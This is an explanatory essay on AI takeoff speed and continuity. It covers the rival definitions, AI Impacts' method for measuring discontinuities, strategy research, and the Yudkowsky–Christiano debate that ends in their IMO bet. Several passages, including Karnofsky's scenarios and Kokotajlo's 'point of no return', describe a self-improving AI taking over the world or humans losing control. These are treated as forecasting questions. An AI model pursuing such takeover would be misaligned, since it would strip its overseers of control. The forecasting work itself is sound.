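# How AI takeoff speed and continuity are studied, and what remains unknown

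## What takeoff speed, continuity and strategy research mean

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing part of human intellectual work to far exceeding all of it. Most writing on the subject uses two milestones, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI can do practically every cognitive task a human professional can do, and superintelligence can do practically all of them far better. A related term, transformative AI, is defined by its effects instead of its abilities, as AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

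People who expect a takeoff disagree about its length, with estimates from days to decades, and about whether AI ability will climb steadily throughout or leap at some point. Both disputes matter because the length of the takeoff, plus any warning before it, is the time governments, AI companies and safety researchers will have to respond. People also use the terms loosely, so two people can agree about every event of the next ten years and still give those events opposite labels.

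### Timeline, speed and continuity

A timeline is the year in which AI reaches some stated level. Takeoff speed is the calendar time between two stated levels of capability or impact. Continuity describes the shape of the path. Progress on a given measure is continuous when each new value is close to what the past trend predicts, and a discontinuity, or jump, is a sudden gain well above that trend. The textbook of CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, treats speed and continuity as separate properties, but older writing often did not separate them. *Takeoff speeds*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), used "fast takeoff" for a breakthrough within a small group and contrasted it with a continuous, widely distributed acceleration, so one pair of labels covered the pace, the shape and the number of groups involved.

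Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares fast but smooth change to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though neighbouring points differ only slightly in height. Tom Davidson (2023) forecast this kind of change in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He predicted that AI would go from being able to automate a fifth of human cognitive work to all of it in about three years, without a sudden jump. Change can also be slow overall but include sudden jumps, as it was in transatlantic travel. The passage from sailing ships to jet aircraft took centuries, but AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, counted at least seven occasions on which crossing speed jumped by more than ten years' worth of earlier progress.

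Timelines and takeoff speeds influence each other, but the direction depends on what is held fixed. In Davidson's simulations, worlds where AGI is easy to build tend to get it early and also have a fast takeoff. But if AGI is equally hard to build in two worlds, the one with the faster takeoff gets it later, because the weaker systems that came first did less to speed up research, as Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* points out. A short timeline on its own is therefore poor evidence about takeoff speed. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* notes that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe now expect AGI within a few years, as the most alarmed people in the field do, but expect it to change the physical world only slowly.

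### Rival definitions of speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, measured takeoff as the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* lists his bands as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one, which leaves weeks unassigned. Clock time is easy to understand, but neither endpoint has an agreed test, and moving one changes the measured speed even if the forecast stays the same. According to Planned Obsolescence, the people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a fairly mild version of it in mind. A milder starting point lengthens the time to superintelligence, so their takeoff looks slow partly because they start counting earlier.

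Christiano replaced both endpoints with world output, which economists already estimate. He calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and likewise over an eight-year interval before the first two-year one. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has recently grown at about 3% a year, which doubles output in about 23 years, so even a "slow" takeoff includes years of growth at about six times the present rate.

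*A slow takeoff might still look fast* illustrates this with a short calculation. It assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output also reaches 1, because total output then grows from 2 to 4 (1 + 3) in a year. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and total output was about 1.01. The economy therefore nearly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output is enough to complete the doubling. AI output has gone from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years, and Christiano's test classes this as a slow takeoff. If AI output had quadrupled each year instead, the test would have classed the takeoff as fast.

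*Takeoff speeds report* restates the test as ratios between successive doubling times. If world output doubles in 24 years, then in 8, then in 2, then in 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In 2017, Christiano guessed that the ratios would all be near 2, while Davidson expected a couple to reach 3 or 4. In the historical estimates that AI Impacts checked, output broke the four-to-one pattern only twice, both times before 3000 BC.

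Ratios like these have no unit of time. An economy that doubles in 400 years, then 200, then 100 has the same ratios as one that doubles in 4 years, then 2, then 1. So although most people cite Christiano's test as a definition of speed, much of what it measures is continuity, meaning whether growth passes through the intermediate rates or skips them.

Davidson's own definition goes back to clock time but starts the clock earlier than Bostrom did, at AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and stops it at 100%. Several of those words have technical meanings:

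- A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts, and the turning of the wrench does not.
- Each task has a weight, proportional to what people earned in 2020 while doing it.
- "Readily" means that organisations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could manage it within a year if they made it a priority.
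- "Automate" asks for more than ability. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace every human who does the task.

Davidson concedes that the 20% starting threshold is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars could meet a 5% threshold, and AI might already be transforming the world before it reached 50%. The 20% threshold corresponds to roughly $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion and about half of that goes to labour. He set the start below human level because he thinks the larger disagreement is about the period between AI that is subhuman but hugely useful and AI that matches people. His best guess for the period Bostrom considers, from AGI to superintelligence, was less than a year.

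The weakness of this definition is that nobody can measure the percentage directly. *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that its main quantities come from a growth model and that no one can straightforwardly measure them today. The list of tasks also becomes outdated as new tasks appear that had no price in 2020.

A more recent proposal, from Planned Obsolescence, measures takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. It asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, robotics, materials and spacecraft would make in each calendar year if AI took over all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On a typical fast view, AI first improves itself for some months while little changes in the physical world, then delivers centuries of technology within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI also improves AI, but this feedback loop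 requires automated factories and chip production, so the same transformation takes years. Many sceptics would answer that the number hardly rises above one. The measure puts all these views on a single scale but, like Davidson's percentage, it is easier to picture than to calculate, because a "year of progress" has to cover a dozen unlike fields.

### Economic output may lag behind capability

*Takeoff speeds report* separates capabilities takeoff, the improvement of AI systems, from impact takeoff, the change they cause in the world, and shows that either can be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very capable AI out of most of the economy for decades, so that the world changes slowly despite a fast capabilities takeoff. Or organisations might adopt advanced systems much more quickly than they adopted crude ones, and then impact would rise more steeply than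 capability. Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably more important and harder to forecast.

Output also has physical limits. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if machines, buildings and technology stay fixed, because thinking cannot fully replace physical inputs. The number of AGIs could therefore grow from a hundred billion to a trillion with little increase in output.

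Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, built the fullest case against output as a yardstick. What people care about, he argues, is the point of no return, the time at which humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk from AI. Faster growth would be an effect of certain AI capabilities after some delay. The point of no return would be an effect of possibly different capabilities after a possibly different delay. Anyone who wants to use the one as a sign of the other has to show that the capabilities and the delays roughly match, and he sees little reason to think they do. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace office workers, for instance, but it might be cheap for a political faction that wants the best adviser in the world. His historical parallel is European conquest. By 1700 European powers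 ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and world output did not really pick up speed until around 1850. (He adds that one should not lean on such analogies, since others would point elsewhere.)

Kokotajlo also describes two futures in which the definitions lead to opposite conclusions. In one, everybody sees AI coming, with many profitable applications, smaller failures that serve as warnings, and many competing companies. But new products take years to spread, so economic growth stays near 3% until after control has been lost, then goes to 300% without stopping at 30%. This takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. In the other, a government requisitions the country's computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output doubles in four years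 before it doubles in one, which makes the takeoff slow by the same test.

His replacement defines slowness by conditions in the period before the point of no return. Takeoff is slower to the extent that there are small failures to learn from, AI systems vary in design, alarm about the risk is widespread, capabilities are spread over many projects, and new technology has already made the world strange. He grants that this gives no precise rule for deciding a case. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano remained unconvinced and expected AI products to be developed so quickly that they would reach the economy in the months or years before much better versions existed.

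The objection seems to show that output is a poor warning sign, because someone who waits for 9% growth before worrying is relying on an indicator that may move last. The objection is weaker against output as a measure of impact, which Davidson continued to use alongside his percentages. Researchers can estimate output but do not yet have a way to score the conditions they care about.

### Continuity belongs to a measure

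The question of whether AI progress is continuous has a clear meaning only for a specific measure of progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists eight possible measures for the cotton gin, including the amount of cotton a worker cleans per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, the number of injuries and the number of gins in use. A new machine might double the amount a worker cleans per day overnight but leave the number of gins in use unchanged for years. Some measures jump for no interesting reason, and such measures are easy to construct, so the AI Impacts researchers tried to exclude them.

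They measure the size of a jump in years of progress at the previous trend. At each data point, a researcher decides what the trend had been until then, calculates how many years that trend would have taken to produce the new gain, and subtracts the years that actually passed. In their example, a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year rose from 600 to 800 in five years. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the jump is worth 95 years. They report a jump of ten years or more as a substantial discontinuity and one of a hundred or more as a large one. Under this rule, a measure that stalls for a century and then catches up all at once has no discontinuity, because it only returns to its earlier trend.

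Whether a jump counts as a discontinuity can depend on how a researcher defines "what the trend had been", including the shape of the trend line and the number of past years it covers. Suppose a measure has grown by 10% a year to reach 100, then jumps at once to 200. On the exponential trend, the jump equals ln 2 / ln 1.1, or about 7.3 years of progress. On a straight line through the past decade, it equals about 16.3 years, because the measure rose from 100 / 1.1¹⁰, about 38.6, to 100 over those ten years, or about 6.1 units a year. With a ten-year threshold, the jump is a discontinuity only on the straight-line trend.

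| Trend before the jump | Pace | Years of progress in the jump from 100 to 200 | Reaches ten years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10% a year | 7.3 | No |
| Straight line, past 5 years | 7.6 units a year | 13.2 | Yes |
| Straight line, past 10 years | 6.1 units a year | 16.3 | Yes |
| Straight line, past 20 years | 4.3 units a year | 23.5 | Yes |

AI Impacts' rules for such cases are to treat a curve that does not bend upward as a straight line, to prefer an exponential when in doubt, and to accept a new, faster trend only after two surprising points in a row. Under those rules the jump above would not count. Real records are messier, and researchers still have to judge where one trend ends and another begins. This judgment can change the result. Treated as one straight line, land speed records contain no jump of more than ten years, but AI Impacts found four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years,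 after splitting the same records into several lines. The project therefore reserves the word "robust" for departures from a trend that was clear beforehand.

When a leap is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, the same improvement counts for fewer years if the earlier trend was steeper. A doubling is worth 23 years of progress in a field that grew by 3% a year, but only one year in a field that already doubled annually. Davidson put the growth in AI software efficiency at about one doubling a year in 2023. On that trend, a sudden improvement would have to be about a thousandfold to reach a ten-year threshold. Yet if a whole takeoff lasts three years, a leap worth two years of progress would cover most of it, and a ten-year threshold would miss it. Thresholds that suit the history of ships and cotton may be much too coarse for AI.

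Even when people agree on the measure, they can disagree about what counts as one trend. World output over the past ten thousand years fits a single curve whose growth rate keeps rising. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* says this history could be called continuous, because one curve covers it, or discontinuous, because the industrial revolution appears suddenly on a scale of millennia. It settles on "continuous, but fast". Some writers use "discontinuity" differently. In the wiki table *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, it is the moment when one project suddenly has far more advanced AI than everyone else combined. This definition concerns the gap between competitors, so it could be met even if every competitor progressed smoothly, provided one had a steeper curve. The table's compiler left question marks throughout, including doubts about whether two of the listed views differ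 at all.

It remains unclear which measure to use for takeoff itself. The natural candidate is the collective ability of all AI systems across all cognitive tasks, but Davidson knew of no straightforward way to measure it. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, cover only narrow parts of that ability. So even if progress on a benchmark was smooth, general ability or the power to do harm may not have grown smoothly.

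### Strategy research and worldview investigations

Definitions of this sort would be a scholastic matter if nobody had to act on them. The people who worked on takeoff mostly came to it because they wanted to decide something. Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson gave that kind of work a name and a place, writing for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. They define strategy research as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal", and they set it in the middle of three levels:

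1. Values research asks what is worth wanting. It is more or less ethics, and it supplies a high-level goal, such as reducing existential risk, the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its prospects.
2. Strategy research takes the goal and looks for the best plan, for instance how to divide money and people among several such risks.
3. Tactics research takes one piece of the plan and asks how to carry it out. Their example is how to build trust between the American and Chinese governments over AI.

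Two other kinds of research support work at all three levels. Informing research establishes what the world is like, and improvement research develops better methods, drawing on fields such as economics and the philosophy of science. Research on takeoff is informing research, because how long the transition to superintelligence will take is a factual question. Answering it doesn't by itself settle what to do, but planners need to estimate when each risk will arrive, and with how much warning, to decide how to divide resources. If they don't consider these questions, they will rely on unexamined guesses.

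Rozendal and colleagues argue that the value of each level depends on the maturity of the field. Early on, progress is slow because the questions are still hard to separate. Then each answer suggests new questions and the work speeds up. Later, the remaining problems are minor or too hard, and effort should move down a level. They place the study of existential risk at the stage where people know roughly what they want but not which actions help, do nothing or do damage. They list "when would an AI takeoff happen?" among the open questions that could shift priorities, which is a question about timing. Their few examples do not include how fast takeoff would go or whether it would come with a jump.

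One of their arguments for strategy research is that it is less likely than direct action to cause harm, in part because its recommendations are general and imprecise and so less likely to be wrong. This argument deserves some suspicion, because being general and imprecise also makes a recommendation less useful, and a planner can't use a claim about takeoff that no event could contradict.

A worldview investigation, by contrast, is a long report on one large question of AI strategy, such as when AGI will arrive or what takeoff will look like. Its author tries to reach a tentative numerical best guess, all things considered. Proponents advise tackling the big question directly and committing to a figure, even though much of the reasoning is shaky and later work will revise it. Such a report often takes a year or more of full-time work. Its defenders believe that short papers seldom go deep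 enough to change anyone's overall view, while critics reply that research normally advances through short pieces that others can check one at a time, and that a writer should publish those first. Davidson's study is a good example of a worldview investigation. Its estimate has been useful to others because a reader who thinks three years is wrong can find the responsible assumption in the model and change it. The risk is that people may repeat the number without its assumptions.

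### Why the answer matters for decisions

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, listed questions whose answers could redirect a great deal of money and talent. Some concern alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their makers intend, and others concern strategy. A third group, on "takeoff dynamics", includes the question of whether to expect a fast or a slow takeoff. He frames this as whether the importance and dangers of AI will be obvious to everyone while there is still time to work on solutions, or whether events will take the world by surprise.

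In an appendix, Karnofsky sketches three possible takeoffs. In an extremely fast takeoff, a self-improving AI goes from not very capable to able to take over the world in weeks or less, with no clear warning, and a small organisation with a small head start may be nearly all that matters. In a fast takeoff, it takes five to ten years to get from a world much like today's to one whose economy at least doubles every year or that has changed as drastically in some other way. A few companies or a single country could gain a decisive lead. In a slow, multipolar takeoff, well over a decade before any point of no return, people widely accept that transformative AI is near or already here, and no major country gets far ahead of the others. Karnofsky assumes these consequences for the sake of the sketch and does not derive them.

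A faster, more concentrated takeoff favours direct work, such as solving alignment problems in advance and closely watching the culture of the few companies and governments likely to lead. A slower one favours broad efforts to improve institutions, because these take years to produce results. But authors define "fast" and "slow" differently, so readers need to check the definitions before applying one author's advice to another's scenario. If growth climbed steadily from 3% to 100% a year over ten years, Karnofsky would call the takeoff fast, but it would be slow by Christiano's test, because output would easily double in the four years before the first one-year doubling.

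Speed and continuity also affect different decisions. Speed in clock time determines how much alignment research can be done between the first clear warning and the moment of danger, whether a law can pass in that time, and whether rivals can catch up with a leader. Continuity determines whether the warning comes at all, and whether the systems researchers can study today resemble the ones that will be dangerous. In a smooth takeoff lasting six months, people would have relevant systems to learn from but very little time to do so. A slow approach with a jump at the end would give them plenty of time, but they might spend it studying the wrong thing. Smoothness also has a risk, because people may get used to each small change and never notice how far things have gone.

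The early literature was thin given these stakes. Karnofsky estimated that fewer than 20 people, across all organisations, worked full-time on economic and strategic questions like those on his list. On takeoff, he pointed to a framework Eliezer Yudkowsky had laid out in 2013, but apart from work Davidson had just begun, he had seen little effort to try different sets of assumptions and narrow the range of plausible scenarios. Similar complaints had appeared earlier in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, a discussion of Bostrom's chapter on takeoff speed. One participant judged the arguments too qualitative to distinguish AI from other technologies, and others could not agree on whether to measure intelligence or economic productivity. Davidson's study partly answered these complaints. A later reviewer of its forum version, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI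 takeoff*, praised the model as "unfortunately" the best in the world. More models have followed, and Planned Obsolescence mentions one from the research organisation Epoch and another from the AI Futures Project, so the complaints apply more to 2022 than to the present.

It remains fairer for continuity than for speed because of how people build the models. Barnard and Robertson, in *AI governance and strategy*, observe that much of the work on timelines and takeoff centres on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI. This work treats every advance as equivalent to some amount of compute. That assumption makes calculation possible, but it also tends to make the modelled progress smooth, because compute grows gradually. Davidson lists as a limitation that his model has capabilities improve continuously with research effort, and he adjusted his final estimates by eye to allow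 for jumps the model could not represent. Because the model assumes smooth progress, the three-year figure is evidence about speed if that assumption holds, but it is not evidence for the assumption itself.

Some arguments about which research to do first rely on the same premise. One current view is that strategists should concentrate on the early part of the AI transition and postpone questions about superintelligence, because somewhat better AI will soon help answer them. Its proponents generally assume some degree of continuity, so that small transformations arrive before the corresponding large ones. The advice is sensible if they are right, but if AI goes from modest help to superintelligence in one step, there will be no period in between when it can help with the postponed questions. Much current planning therefore depends on a claim about continuity that planners have mostly assumed.

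Barnard and Robertson warn that strategy and forecasting research easily becomes vague or unscientific, which is why some commentators advise junior researchers to avoid it. They themselves advise only that those who take it up try especially hard to find empirical or otherwise solid methods, and they give Epoch's data work and Davidson's report as examples. Readers can apply this standard by breaking it into questions to ask about any takeoff result.

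A study's design can limit or skew what it finds. A simulation that assumes smooth progress cannot produce a jump. AI Impacts looked for jumps where people had suggested there might be some, and says its cases are skewed towards them, so the number of jumps it found cannot serve as a base rate. The circumstances of each case may still be instructive.

Takeoff speed and continuity require different evidence. A doubling time is evidence about speed, while whether a measure's next value fell on its earlier trend is evidence about continuity, for that measure and over that period.

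Another test of this research is whether it would change a decision. Distinguishing a three-year takeoff from a four-year one would alter few plans, but distinguishing weeks from a decade would move a funder from one of Karnofsky's dynamics to another. Good evidence on whether the last stretch before superintelligence will resemble the period before it would do the same.

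## Arguments for and against a sudden jump in AI capability

For most of the takeoff debate, nobody had data on advanced AI, so people argued from what they knew about brains, evolution and earlier inventions. They made assumptions about how closely AI would resemble these and inferred what the final period before superintelligence should look like. They produced either a probability or a list of points on which two people disagreed.

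The disputed claim is that AI will go from unimpressive to superhuman with little in between. Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) describes the typical version, which supporters and critics both call "foom", in which a small team builds a system that makes the whole jump in a very short time. Ben Garfinkel, who re-examined the classic arguments for AI risk in 2020, called this the "brain in a box" scenario and complained that those arguments mostly took it for granted. People who argue for it appeal to human evolution, a missing ingredient, or a threshold at which AI begins to improve itself.

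### Human evolution

Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, and their lineages separated only about seven million years ago. Yet only humans build reactors and spacecraft. So a modest change to a brain, made quickly by evolutionary standards, can bring an enormous gain in ability. If AI designs are like brains in this respect, a modest change to one may someday bring a similar gain.

Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) uses rough numbers to compare AI progress with evolution. The steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each multiplied the number of neurons by about four, but only the step to humans led to mathematics and control of the planet. That step took seven million years, or 1.4% of the 500 million since the Cambrian period. The same share of the history of AI research, counted from 1955, is about one year. The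 comparison is forced, as Alexander acknowledges. If it held, AI would pass from chimpanzee level to human level too quickly for the world economy to double on the way, and the takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's output test.

Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the things humans turned out to be good at. A talent for science would have done little to help chimpanzees survive and reproduce. A process that optimises one quantity can miss easy gains in another for millions of years, then make them all at once when conditions change. AI companies aim directly at usefulness, so they should make such gains as they become available. Alexander compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it opens one, but few companies that care about profit make this mistake. Katja Grace, in AI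 Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), adds that humans may owe their success less to better individual brains than to language, which let them pool their discoveries.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who has argued for a jump the longest, answered this in a 2021 exchange with Christiano, which the two published as a transcript. He granted that deliberate optimisation should change the curve somewhat. But he argued that small changes can produce abilities far beyond those selected for, since evolution selected apes for tasks like chipping handaxes and the result could also do nuclear engineering. AI developers optimise for different things than evolution did, but in his view that doesn't show that useful intermediate designs also exist.

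*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, divides the matter into two questions: whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue every simple, powerful change to their AI systems. Christiano's argument needs a yes to both, and biology can help answer only the first. Writing the critique moved its author only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. That seems about right, because the argument rests on the single case of human evolution, which shows that an optimising process can produce a jump but not how often this happens.

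### A missing ingredient

Some inventions do almost nothing until the last part is in place. For example, a simulation of a human brain that was 99% finished would presumably have far less than 99% of a person's abilities. If general intelligence works this way, researchers could add one component after another with little visible progress, and whoever added the last one would suddenly have a generally intelligent system. In one variant of this argument, intelligence is a single simple algorithm. Its supporters point out that evolution found intelligence fairly quickly, and that the mental moves needed to play Go may be most of those needed for a large class of intellectual work.

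The usual argument against a sudden jump is that important inventions have worse predecessors. Christiano argued in 2018 that a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will make the worse version first. He added that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world. In response to the argument that a single algorithm could cause a jump, AI Impacts says that large jumps have been rare even though society has invented many simple things.

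Yudkowsky accepts that predecessors exist but denies that a predecessor with 95% of the technology has anything like 95% of the effect, or even 10%. For example, the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction had a predecessor an hour earlier that was almost critical. He also notes that nobody released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The objection is a good one, because the predecessor argument gives no reason why a technology's effects should grow in proportion to its components. His examples are weaker as evidence of how often sudden jumps happen, which is a question for the historical studies. He chose them for their suddenness, and he concedes that history may dwell on the more interesting cases.

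Competition might keep a technology's consequences from jumping even when the performance of one component does. Grace gives the example of a gun that is a hundred times more useful if its bullets travel just over 500 metres per second than just under. Manufacturers whose guns reach 100 metres per second would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build one that passes 500. Bullet speed would then jump, but value for money would not, because the new gun would cost so much more. By this reasoning, the measures people care about most should improve most smoothly, provided that somebody is already working hard on them.

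Christiano relies on that condition to explain AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human Go players. Individual programmers had written Go programs until a large laboratory took over, and he thinks even then the jump amounted to only a few years of progress. By the time of AGI, he expects companies to have invested trillions of dollars and used up the easy gains. He would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending on AI research went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

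Yudkowsky replied that heavy spending across a broad field may not fund the work that leads to a breakthrough. The Wright brothers worked while others spent far more on transport in general, and AlphaGo's small team worked while other companies spent billions on software. He borrowed the word "secrets" from the investor Peter Thiel, who uses it for valuable knowledge that few people have, and said that Christiano's forecast assumes there is no secret on the path to AGI. Whether AGI lies in the crowded part of the field is one of their clearer disagreements. Recent events somewhat favour Christiano's view. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the same mathematical milestone within days of each other, and *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that they took somewhat different approaches. But comparing the leaders would not reveal a method that nobody is trying.

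A version of the missing-ingredient argument still has some support inside the industry. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rejects most specific arguments for a jump but finds the argument from thresholds the most compelling. On this argument, reasoning might at some point become coherent enough to unlock several new abilities at once. The paper's example is chain of thought, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps, a technique that helps only models above a certain size. However, performance with chain of thought improves smoothly as models grow, and the threshold is the size at which it overtakes direct answers. The best technique can therefore change suddenly without a sudden change in performance.

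### A threshold for self-improvement

Unlike ships and guns, AI may eventually do the research that improves it. Those who argue for a jump add that this feedback has a threshold. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to k further improvements, the series dies out when k is below 1, but when k is above 1 it grows until something stops it. A small advance could take k from 0.999 to 1.001 and so start self-sustaining growth, which Yudkowsky compares to a nuclear pile going critical.

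The comparison leaves out how long each round takes. At k = 1.001, a process needs about 690 rounds to double. A round takes a fraction of a second in a reactor, but in AI research it has usually taken months of experiments and training. Crossing the threshold would be sudden only if the rounds became very short or k kept rising quickly. Alexander objects instead that he sees nothing in AI research that corresponds to neutrons escaping from a pile, and that any AI that can reliably improve itself is therefore already "critical" in some sense.

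Christiano replies that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. He expects AI to double the speed of the whole field at some point, then double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. He argues that machines should overtake human researchers when the two are about equally productive, so progress at that point should be about as fast as it was shortly before. He estimates that AI's impact would then take around a year to double, while Yudkowsky expects it to take days or weeks.

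Yudkowsky answered that "before" could mean a month before, or an hour. Humans took about 10,000 years to get from small improvements in their own thinking to building AI, which is a very short time by evolutionary standards. He also doubted that anyone could say how fast AI was progressing, and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would measure. Alexander sided with Christiano here. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work but still need a professor for the hardest problems, so partial ability can clearly speed up research. A sudden jump would require a long stretch in which better AI adds almost nothing, followed immediately by superintelligence. Alexander thought such a specific claim needed its own evidence, and he saw none.

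The feedback may also never run away. Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), notes that such loops can peter out, so anyone who expects an explosion has to justify that assumption. Grace similarly notes that positive feedback is common in the world but very rarely comes to dominate it. The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case against an explosion in his 2024 critique of the singularity hypothesis, which *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites among works that find the hypothesis's growth premises undersupported. Thorstad argues, among other things, that good ideas become harder to find and that research can go no faster than its bottlenecks allow.

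Alexander illustrates the opposing forces with a thought experiment in which a man replaces his brain with an editable computer and needs a year to find an improvement worth one IQ point. The next improvement may take longer, because he has used the easiest idea, or less time, because he is now smarter. In many sciences, the number of researchers has grown exponentially while the rate of discovery has stayed constant, which supports Thorstad, but those researchers were not getting smarter. Yudkowsky made a similar reply to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected chips to keep improving at their old pace even after superintelligence arrived. A mind running a million times faster than a human one does a year of thinking in about 31 seconds, so there is little reason to expect its next generation of chips to take the usual eighteen months.

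Diminishing returns make it likely that growth stops at some point, but the quantities in the growth equations are needed to tell whether it stops before or after AI has far surpassed humans.

Strong feedback from self-improvement is not by itself a reason to expect a jump, as Sammy Martin argued in 2020 when he compared the old arguments with the new. Both camps expect very fast progress once AI matches people at everything, and the self-improvement argument mainly supports that shared expectation. They disagree about whether progress speeds up steadily until then or stays at an ordinary pace until some threshold. Martin thought the answer depended on how AGI will work, which is hard to know before anyone has built it.

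### Two debates and a bet

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether AI capability would jump suddenly on a blog in late 2008, and the exchange became a landmark for people interested in the future of AI. MIRI, a research institute, published it as a book, along with a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate and a technical report by Yudkowsky. Hanson expected a gradual transition like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, made up of many inventions by many people. He thought the first human-like AIs would be software copies of human brains. Yudkowsky expected AI to reach superintelligence in anywhere from hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting, through some mix of more computing power and the AI's own research.

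Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain copying, so Hanson's route now looks unlikely. Yudkowsky also argues that AlphaGo, the text generator GPT-3 and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2 are evidence against Hanson, because general methods got further than Hanson had allowed. He admits that they also got further than he had argued himself. But these results mostly concern how general AI methods are. A general method can still improve gradually, and the results don't show that the final approach to superintelligence will be sudden.

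By 2021 Christiano had become the main defender of the gradual view, although according to Alexander, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. On 14 September Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's *Takeoff speeds*, and the two then talked in a chat room for several hours. Christiano predicted that AI would become steadily more useful in one industry after another and that investment would rise rapidly. He thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. He expected Codex, OpenAI's new programming assistant, to earn under $10 million a year at first and then roughly double its revenue annually. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep world economic growth at about 5% until an AI killed everyone. He thought the system that did this might be an odd prototype that had never earned much money.

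They then spent much of the conversation looking for something to bet on. Yudkowsky would not have been surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and most programmers adopted it. He offered to bet on every outcome except the one Christiano forecast, but Christiano wanted a number that either of them could overshoot. Yudkowsky thought a bet on revenue would be unfair because competition can keep prices low while the technology improves. A bet on world growth could pay Christiano in advance, while Yudkowsky could win only when the world was ending. Both expected trends to continue in the near term, but Yudkowsky said his account looks like business as usual until a sudden end.

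They also disagreed about the past. In a conversation a few days later, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky were still disputing how big a jump AlphaGo had been, five years after its best-known victory. That autumn, as new results appeared, Christiano and Yudkowsky judged whose view each one supported. Yudkowsky counted one as slight evidence for Christiano's view, and thought another, a system reported to learn Atari games from unusually little play, flatly contradicted it.

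In the comments under the transcript, Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found an event to which they gave different probabilities, which was an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano started at about 1% for 2024, looked up past problems and medal thresholds, and ended at 8% for the whole period. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano measured the stakes in bits, with one bit going to whoever had given the actual outcome twice the other's probability. Yudkowsky would gain one bit if an AI won gold, because 16% is twice 8%, while Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit if none did, because his 92% for that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

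*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that in July 2025 an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Google announced a gold the following Monday. Christiano accepted that the prediction had come true. He had said beforehand that he might then raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he also wrote on the same page that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* found little new in the result itself. Google's system had already solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad in May, and the July models failed on the hardest IMO problem. The medal was therefore surprising given what people expected in 2021, but only a small step beyond what AI could do two months earlier.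 Christiano had expected it to come later, which is mainly an error about timelines.

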